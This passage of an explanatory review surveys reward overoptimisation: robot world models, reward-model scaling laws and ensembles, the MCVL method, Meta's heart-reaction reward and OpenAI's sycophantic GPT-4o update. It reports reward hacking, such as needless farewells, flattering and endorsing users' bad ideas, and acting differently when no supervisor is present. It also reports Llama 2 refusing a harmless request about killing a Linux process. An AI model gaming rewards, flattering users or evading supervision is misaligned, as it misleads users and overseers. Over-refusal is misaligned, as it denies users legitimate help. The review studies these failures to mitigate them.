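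Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used disagreement to train a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their model had five prediction networks and learned from recordings of a policy that already walked well. With λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly under what the paper calls real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or couldn't walk at all. With λ at 2 or more, the policies were too cautious. An intermediate value worked best, as in the example with three gaits. The team reports that a policy trained this way also walked successfully on the physical robot.

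Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the code and trained model that Li and colleagues released. Over simulated runs of 100 steps (two seconds), disagreement ranked the model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but greatly understated their size. If disagreement were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would lie within it. Even at the first step, only 16% did, and disagreement was on average 8.3 times smaller than the error.

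One cause is that the five prediction networks share 89% of their parameters, so any error in the shared part affects all five. In Singh's own experiments, five fully separate models roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so the improvement may not be due to independence alone.

Another cause is that the released test code feeds the average of the five networks' predictions back to all five at each step, so their differences cannot build up. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors lay within the networks' disagreement. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%.

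MOPO's guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the error, so its size matters as well as its ranking. A larger λ could make up for a constant shortfall, but in the released model the necessary factor grows from 6.6 at the first step to 31 over 100 steps. Much of that growth is accumulated error, which a penalty on individual steps is not meant to measure, but the penalty is meant to cover the error at the first step, and it falls short there too. Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policies, so it remains unclear how much the understated errors harm a policy. Only a narrow range of λ values worked for Li and colleagues, which suggests that the penalty's scale has to be found by trial in any case.

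### Robot policies trained inside video models

Since 2025, several groups have trained vision-language-action policies in video world models. These policies take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They usually learn first by imitating demonstrations and then improve through reinforcement learning.

According to *VLAW* (2026), world models are trained mostly on recordings of successful demonstrations, so they predict success too often. A model trained on few examples of a gripper missing an object may generate a video in which the object rises anyway, and *DreamTrue* found this error. When a policy is trained in such a model, each false success makes the policy more likely to repeat the failed grasp.

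One correction is to add failed attempts to the world model's training data. *VLAW* runs the policy on a real robot, labels each attempt as a success or failure, and trains the world model further on both. *ProWorld* (2026) takes failed attempts from a conventional simulator instead, but uses the resulting model to evaluate policies rather than train them. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a policy in a world model that can generate failed attempts, then adds runs of the updated policy to the model's training data. These runs, like the quadruped's real trials during its search, cover behaviours that training currently favours.

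Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, combined three corrections:

- They changed the video model to reduce drift, for instance by giving it the first image of the run again at every step as a fixed reference.
- They started some simulated runs shortly before a critical moment, especially one where the current policy had failed. The model then had fewer steps in which to accumulate errors before the grasp.
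- After a first round of training, they collected new runs from the improved policy and used them to update the model.

The team tested the method on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks in a conventional simulator. Each method could use 2,500 simulator runs per group of ten tasks. WoVR used 1,500 of them on the original policy and 1,000 on the improved one. The results below are for policies that began with a single demonstration of each task.

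| Training after imitation | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier method with a video model | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

With the same number of runs, training in the video model helped more than training directly in the target environment, because the model could generate many more attempts. WMPO gained nothing on long tasks, where errors have the most time to compound. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that its world model was too unreliable for long tasks, and they show examples in which a model generates a successful grasp although the real attempt fails. The success rates do not measure exploitation directly, which would require comparing success in the video model with success in LIBERO over the course of training. WoVR also used a larger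 video model than WMPO, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from each correction.

Average success rose from 88.1% to 96.0% for policies that began with the full set of demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues also report consistent gains on several real robots. A follow-up, *WoVR+* (2026), includes real-robot tests with several tasks and longer sequences of skills. The LIBERO percentages don't measure performance under real friction, lighting or camera noise.

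*HaWMPO* (2026) is closer to MOPO. It trains a separate detector network to estimate how far the video of each generated run departs from what would really happen, and uses this hallucination score in reinforcement learning to reduce the influence of false successes. Unlike disagreement between world models, the score could reveal a mistake that several of them share, if the detector has learned from examples of it. But the score is also a learned estimate, and a policy that changes during training may produce hallucinations unlike any in the detector's training data.

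## Learned reward models under increasing optimisation

The reward models that guide reinforcement learning from human feedback are learned estimates too, so training can overoptimise them. Early in training, higher-scoring answers are usually better, but later the model's answers can get worse while their scores keep rising.

### A large reward model as the standard of truth

To find out when the decline begins, researchers need to know how good the answers are at many stages of optimisation, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models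 of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model learned to estimate the gold score, and the team could check its estimates against the gold score itself as often as they liked.

The team optimised against the small models in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest estimated score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

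One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest, with an estimated score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it ranked a sentence about tornadoes highest, with an estimated score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But results for single questions are erratic, and the gold model also makes mistakes. The highest-ranked of 30,000 answers was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

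### Where the curves peak

Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell in a regular way. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, they used its square root, d = √KL. The fitted curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

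where R is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. Both depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The KL divergence follows directly from the number of candidates:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

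With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers.

| Candidates, n | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 24 million is, on average, no better than a single answer from the starting policy. If a better reward model halved β, the peak gain would double to 2 and move to d = 4, but reaching it would take those same 24 million candidates. With any realistic number of candidates, the decline would not appear.

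Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data already collected.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 2.7 to 4.5. The formula for the gold score cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other.

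The usual KL penalty did not improve the policy's gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it sooner. The team cautions that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the second curve to direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found the same rise and fall. This curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than the logarithm in the formula.

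### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model cannot by itself explain the decline. Suppose the estimated score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. For an answer with an estimated score of x̂, the expected true score is

x̂ · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If X and Z have equal variance, the policy still improves, but only by half as much as the estimate does.

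Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison the reward model learned from, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They associate this kind of error with β and the other kind mainly with α. Larger reward models have a smaller β, which they interpret as an improvement in robustness.

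Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help mainly with the second kind. The team calculated that splitting a run of total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites this analysis to support its claim that repeated retraining brings diminishing gains. However, the result is a calculation that assumes α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which the team did not test.

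### More data and larger models

Larger reward models reached a higher peak gold score, at a greater distance from the starting policy. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with model size.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A model that gives both answers in a pair an even chance has a loss of 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons the average loss was 0.686, and training on the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684. With 8,000 different comparisons it fell to 0.655. The small models evidently needed more information, which repeating the same comparisons could not provide. Larger reward models learned faster above the threshold, but they did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving on chance. The latter finding contradicted other results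 inside OpenAI.

Policy size had little effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two policy sizes. It also cites experiments with misspecified rewards in which more capable agents often reached higher training scores but lower true scores. It is still unsettled whether stronger policies exploit a fixed reward model more.

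Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the rule for data that the 2022 experiments had lacked. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and says nothing about the rest. At best, then, a policy can pick the best answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of m such draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the average. A limit K on the KL divergence restricts the gain separately, to σ√(2K). Together,

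gain ≤ σ√( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

In practice, the KL budget should grow roughly with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

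To test this, the team treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, or "gold" scores, and trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This establishes that the peak grows very slowly with M, but it is less clear that growth follows √(log M) rather than log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better. The close fit also suggests there was no sudden threshold at 2,000 comparisons, so that threshold may be a property of the older models or of how the 2022 team collected its data.

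The theory does not explain why the gold score eventually falls, because its estimate is the best possible inference from the comparisons. Optimising such an estimate further makes the true gain level off but not fall. The decline in real systems suggests that reward models' estimates go beyond what their data justify. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train any policies. Their second optimisation method, a stand-in for reinforcement learning, only reweighted answers from the starting policy.

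### Averaging several reward models

If each reward model makes different mistakes, training several and penalising their disagreement should make exploitation harder. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and groups of five smaller models. The five models in each group started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, but with different random seeds. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

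They compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r₅:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance

Suppose four of five reward models give an exploit a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give an honest answer 2. Ranking by the mean favours the exploit, 2.2 to 2. Ranking by the minimum favours the honest answer, 2 to −1. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, also favours the honest answer, because the exploit's score falls to 0.92 while the honest answer's stays at 2.

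In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, there was no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, but there was with the mean when labels were noisy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three methods raised the final gold score above the average for single models, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Combining four or five models gave most of the benefit.

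Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum of the five models' scores or penalising their variance reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that performance suffered. When the team optimised the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times during training, compared with only about 20% under the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy trained on the mean had been exploiting whichever model overrated an answer.

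Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained reward models on human judgements rather than a gold model's labels. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. To vary how much the reward models in a group had in common, they built groups from either one pretrained model or five different ones.

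The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely, including on answers that models from other runs rated lower. An ensemble whose members differ only in their later training therefore lacks much of the disagreement that ensembles rely on.

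In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised the win rate to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. After reinforcement learning, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons found more reward hacking than the first judge did, so the first judge probably shared some of the errors it was supposed to detect.

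Several exploits persisted even with separate pretraining. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. When models were trained to summarise using human preferences, their summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which lowers the chance of an error but also makes the summaries less informative.

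All five reward models rated these changes highly. As with the learned dynamics models, they shared a mistake and did not disagree, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalising variance could correct it. In the earlier example, if the fifth model also gave the exploit 3, the exploit would score 3 under every rule and beat the honest answer. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles usually express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from their data, where optimisation can lead a policy.

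Unlike dynamics models, the reward models in an ensemble may score answers from different baselines, because training on comparisons determines only the difference between two answers' scores. One model may add 5 to the score of every answer to a question and another may subtract 5, which would make the minimum or variance of their scores meaningless. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that keeps the scores in each pair centred near zero.

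More recent research has concentrated on reducing the computing resources needed. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that share one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added modules, methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one, and reward models that route each input to specialised parts. It reports that ensembles with small added modules resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate final layers. But these methods usually save resources by sharing more of the network, and the 2023 results suggest that models with the same pretraining share errors. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, giving the scorer more reasoning ability does not reliably solve the problem either.

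### Objective mismatch

Researchers normally judge a reward model by how often it predicts people's choices in held-out comparisons. They then use it as the target of an optimiser, which will produce answers outside those comparisons. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this gap between evaluation and use "objective mismatch", a term from research on learned dynamics, where the most accurate model of an environment does not necessarily yield the best policy.

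Engineers tend to assume that a policy with a higher reward is better, that an accurate reward model reflects what users want, and that standard tests of the finished policy show both. Each assumption can fail independently of the others. For instance, the chat version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a computer program. Its training had evidently rewarded caution where caution was useless to the user.

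The evidence is mixed on whether held-out accuracy predicts robustness. Gao and colleagues found weak support for the idea that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that had nearly equal accuracy but led to noticeably different policies. Loss may predict the average result for a type of reward model but not which exploits a particular one will allow. Lambert and Calandra recommend studying the links between reward model training, policy training and evaluation one at a time, keeping the others fixed, because otherwise the reward model and the evaluation can come to share flaws.

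### Letting an earlier estimate screen new experience

The methods so far use the learned estimate to score behaviour, but *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses it to decide what an agent may learn from. In its method, MCVL, the agent first learns a reward model r̂(s, a) and a value function Q(s, a) from experience that contains no exploits. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s.

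During later training, each new piece of experience consists of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. If the reward is close to what r̂ predicts, the agent keeps the experience. If not, the method runs a check:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states.
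3. It scores each run with the current r̂ and Q, which stay fixed during the check.
4. It keeps the new experience if the first copy scores at least as well as the second. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score for a run of n steps is

r̂(s₀, a₀) + γ r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a button unexpectedly pays 5 points. The copy that learns from this may spend its time pressing the button, and if r̂ gives no credit for that, its score falls and the agent never stores the experience. If pressing the button doesn't interfere with the task, the scores stay equal and the agent may learn from it.

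If the score is always within ε of a policy's true return, the check rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and keeps any that would raise it by more than 2ε. But ε can be large. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 100 steps, an error of 0.1 in each predicted reward can add up to 6.3, before counting errors in Q. The guarantee also requires accurate scores for the policy that exploits the flaw, and the initial data deliberately contain no examples of that exploit.

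Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four small grid worlds and three simulated bodies, each with a known exploit.

| Environment | Intended task | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upwards | Press a +5 button repeatedly while pushing the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | Enter a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
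| Rocks and Diamonds | Favour diamonds over rocks | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay +10 |
| Reacher | Control a jointed arm | Hold the arm in a small region to collect a hidden +50 |
| Ant | Run on four legs | Trigger a false sensor reading through hard contact at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run on two legs | Trigger a false sensor reading by running with the front low |

The team compared MCVL with the same learning algorithm without the check, an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, and a policy that stopped learning after the initial data, running each ten times. Without the check, the algorithm learned the exploits. MCVL's true performance was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven environments, while the policy that stopped learning did much worse on the simulated bodies. In a version of Box Moving where pressing the button did not hinder the task, MCVL accepted all the new experience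 and reached the same policy as the Oracle.

Much of the protection came from the initial reward model, r̂. In a further control, the team removed the check and trained the agent on r̂'s frozen predictions, and the agent still matched the Oracle in five of the seven environments. This simpler method failed where r̂ had errors. In Absent Supervisor, the agent learned the exploit. In one of the Ant runs, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed, which is another case of overoptimising a learned reward. The check is therefore most useful when the initial reward model is imperfect, though only a few cases support this.

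The two-copy comparison also did better than simpler checks. Discarding every surprising reward removed useful experience along with the exploits. Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not work reliably, because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time a difference appeared, the value function and the reward model had already learned to favour the exploit. Replacing suspicious rewards with large penalties worked less well than discarding the experience, because the forecast copies learned to avoid the exploit and the check could no longer detect it.

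Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy, as a KL penalty does, would often have failed in these environments. If the exploit and the ideal policy are equally far from the trusted one, and the exploit scores higher, no penalty on distance will favour the ideal policy. The team calculated whether any penalty weight would rank the Oracle's policy first among finished policies in the grid worlds. No weight did so in any of the ten runs of Rocks and Diamonds. In Absent Supervisor, some weight did in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how the team measured distance and derived the policies.

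MCVL can work with little initial data. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training were enough for all ten runs to avoid the exploit, even though most had not yet mastered the safe version. Without initial training, MCVL did no better than the unprotected algorithm. The initial data must be free of exploits, whereas the quadruped's surrogate needed trials of bad gaits to recognise them.

For the simulated bodies, random movement provided suitable data because it rarely triggered the false rewards. In the grid worlds, random exploration found the exploits quickly, so the team built safe versions with the button, bucket or switch removed, and one where the supervisor was always present. A designer who can do this already knows about the exploit and might repair the training environment instead. The method is more useful where exploits are too rare to appear in early experience but common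 enough for a trained agent to find.

The comparison of the two copies also depends on how the method predicts their behaviour. In most tests, the method ran the copies in the true simulated environment, although a learned model worked in Box Moving. In Tomato Watering, it needed a model that tracked the tomatoes' actual state, because the agent's observations after entering the bucket would have made the exploit look successful. The checks made training on the simulated bodies 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

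MCVL also cannot correct a reward that is wrong in ordinary experience. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, the boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect points. A reward model trained on ordinary play would learn that those points are valuable, so the check would let the agent learn to circle.

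## Predicted user reactions as a reward at Meta and OpenAI

Companies that run chatbots can record reactions from millions of people at little cost, so they don't face the shortage of real data that limited the robot experiments. But a heart or a thumbs-up only shows that one user liked one answer at that moment. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each described adding such a signal to their existing rewards. Meta's model began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas.

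### Choosing the heart reaction

Developers usually pay annotators to judge answers using written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that these judgements may not reflect what ordinary users want. Their team at Meta looked to the company's chatbot, Meta AI, for a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to lasting satisfaction.

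To check whether reactions were linked to lasting satisfaction, the team compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for differences such as the number of messages sent. Users whose share of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team chose the heart, which users give by pressing and holding a message.

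Someone who already enjoys the chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so these figures do not show that hearts make people stay. Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction directly.

### The classifier

The learned estimate in this case is a classifier that predicts

P[Love] = Pr( heart reaction | conversation so far, response )

The team built the predictor from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It takes as input up to ten turns of conversation and the chatbot's latest response, and estimates the probability that the user will react with a heart.

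Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so a random million messages would contain about 1,000 hearts. The team put together a million examples in which 10% had a heart, which gave the classifier 100,000 positive cases to learn from. As a result, its scores overstate the real probability of a heart. The odds of a heart are about 111 times higher in the training data than in real use, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%. Choosing between answers depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same.

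Each heart applies to a single response, whereas annotators usually compare two responses to the same message. The classifier therefore has to distinguish users who liked the response from users who were simply in a good mood. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing one response from each pair in a public set of paired comparisons. A model trained on the remaining responses was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on full pairs, and the difference became marginal above 100,000 examples.

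On 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen message with a heart above a randomly chosen message without one 85% of the time. The correlation between score and length was only 0.10, so the classifier gave the policy little reward for writing longer answers.

The team also tested whether the classifier could predict how users would react to a new model. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them optimised for hearts, and calculated each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had measured when it tried the versions on real users. The approximate 95% interval is 0.80 to 0.99, calculated with the same method as for the robot policies. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta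 could use the classifier to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

The classifier had known weaknesses before anyone optimised for its scores. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward.

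### Training and the live test

The team trained three models from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, varying only the weight given to predicted heart reactions. Training also used two other rewards, which came from reward models trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty.

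Meta then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to different versions of the product and comparing their behaviour. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
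| Change in real heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

From a starting rate of 0.1%, a rise of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate model and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many prompts and give many hearts. The moderate model's gain is barely significant even before correcting for this, but the aggressive model's gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

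Judging by its average scores, the classifier had predicted increases of 18% and 33%, which are somewhat higher than the observed increases but within both intervals. The comparison is rough, because the scores come from a fixed set of prompts and are on an inflated scale. Still, actual hearts rose along with predicted hearts under optimisation, whereas the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured eventually fell while the estimates kept rising.

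Helpfulness scores fell by 0.07 points in the moderate model and 0.25 in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues give these losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for scores with no fixed zero. By the logistic formula for reward models, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate model's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive model's about 56% of the time. All three models were also trained to raise this helpfulness score, so it is not an independent measure, and the true losses could be larger or smaller.

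Some of the drop in helpfulness may have nothing to do with hearts. Helpfulness had 70% of the total weight in the baseline but 54% in the aggressive model, and Han and colleagues describe the training budget as fixed. A third objective unrelated to hearts might also have lowered helpfulness by taking up part of that budget.

On prompts designed to provoke safety violations, the violation rate rose by a little over one percentage point in both models. Tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations further. The reported figures have no error margins, so the rise could be partly due to chance.

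### Needless farewells

Users often give a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note. In the classifier's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye where it made no sense. When one user greeted the chatbot, an optimised model replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish several times, the aggressive model said goodbye each time. Both optimised models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

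Han and colleagues read conversations from the models and report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive one. The moderate model did not repeat its farewells in the same way, but its use of "bye" had already nearly tripled, so the exploit seems to have grown with the weight rather than appearing suddenly at 0.3.

Farewells can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Even if each additional "bye" doubled a response's chance of getting a heart, the overall rate of hearts would rise by only about 2%, and it rose by 28%. The most visible other change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship conversations, which had also supplied many of the hearts in the training data.

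Even the assumption that each farewell doubles the chance of a heart probably overstates the effect. In ordinary conversations, people say goodbye when they have got what they came for, so the user's satisfaction may cause both the farewell and the heart. Satisfaction does not explain a farewell in reply to a greeting. The classifier may therefore have overrated needless farewells, which would make them an exploit of its errors, much like the gaits that exploited a surrogate's errors. The published results do not show how often needless farewells received hearts, so they cannot confirm whether this happened.

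### The gap between a heart and a good answer

The predicted rate of heart reactions can differ from the real rate, and the real rate can differ from how well the chatbot serves its users. Either gap can cause training to reward the wrong behaviour. The live test showed that the first gap was small on average. The second is harder to measure, but the helpfulness score and the farewells suggest that it grew.

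In the robot experiments, the real trials measured the distance a robot walked, which was what the researchers wanted to improve, so more accurate predictions of it led to better robots. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would reward whatever earns hearts, even if it doesn't help the user. A user may thank the chatbot for a reassuring but false answer about a medicine because they cannot check it, yet close the window without reacting after getting correct help with a spreadsheet. Hearts also reflect how users feel before they have acted on the advice.

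More data of the same kind helps when the classifier mispredicts hearts, but not when hearts are a poor measure of usefulness. If users dislike needless farewells, new data from the optimised model will include farewells that received no hearts, and the classifier can learn to score them lower. If users like a cheerful tone, cheerful answers will still earn hearts in the new data, whether or not they are more useful. An ensemble or an uncertainty penalty would not help with tone either, because classifiers that all predict hearts correctly will agree.

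The classifier's link with retention suggests that the live test's rise in hearts would have little effect on whether users stay. In the retention study, a 10-point difference in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. If that share means hearts per message, the live test's rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would, taken at face value, raise those odds by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues suspect that the farewells may even harm long-term engagement.

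They propose optimising predicted hearts only among answers with a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the rewards together. Suppose a user sends an unclear message. In this invented example, a clarifying question scores 6 out of ten for helpfulness and 2 for hearts, while a farewell scores 4 and 8. If the rewards are added with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on hearts, the question has the higher total, 4.4 to 3.6. If the weight on hearts rises to 0.3, the farewell has the higher total, 5.2 to 4.8. If answers must score at least 5 for helpfulness, the farewell is excluded however high its hearts score is.

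Meta's training gave even less protection than the weighted sum in this example. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so apparently no helpfulness score directly offset the reward for a farewell on the prompts where the policy was earning predicted hearts. A constraint would correct that, but only as far as the helpfulness model detects unhelpful answers. For now, the team found that trying several weights was effective in limiting the problem. They could tell that a weight was too high only because they read the resulting conversations.

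### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them when honesty requires disagreement or correction. According to the company, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

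OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the relative weights of these rewards shape the result. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher training data.

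Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the existing rewards favour an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.20 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.08. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.12, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, which tests of each change alone would not reveal.

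OpenAI had tested the combined model before release, with mixed results:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those that decided on release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

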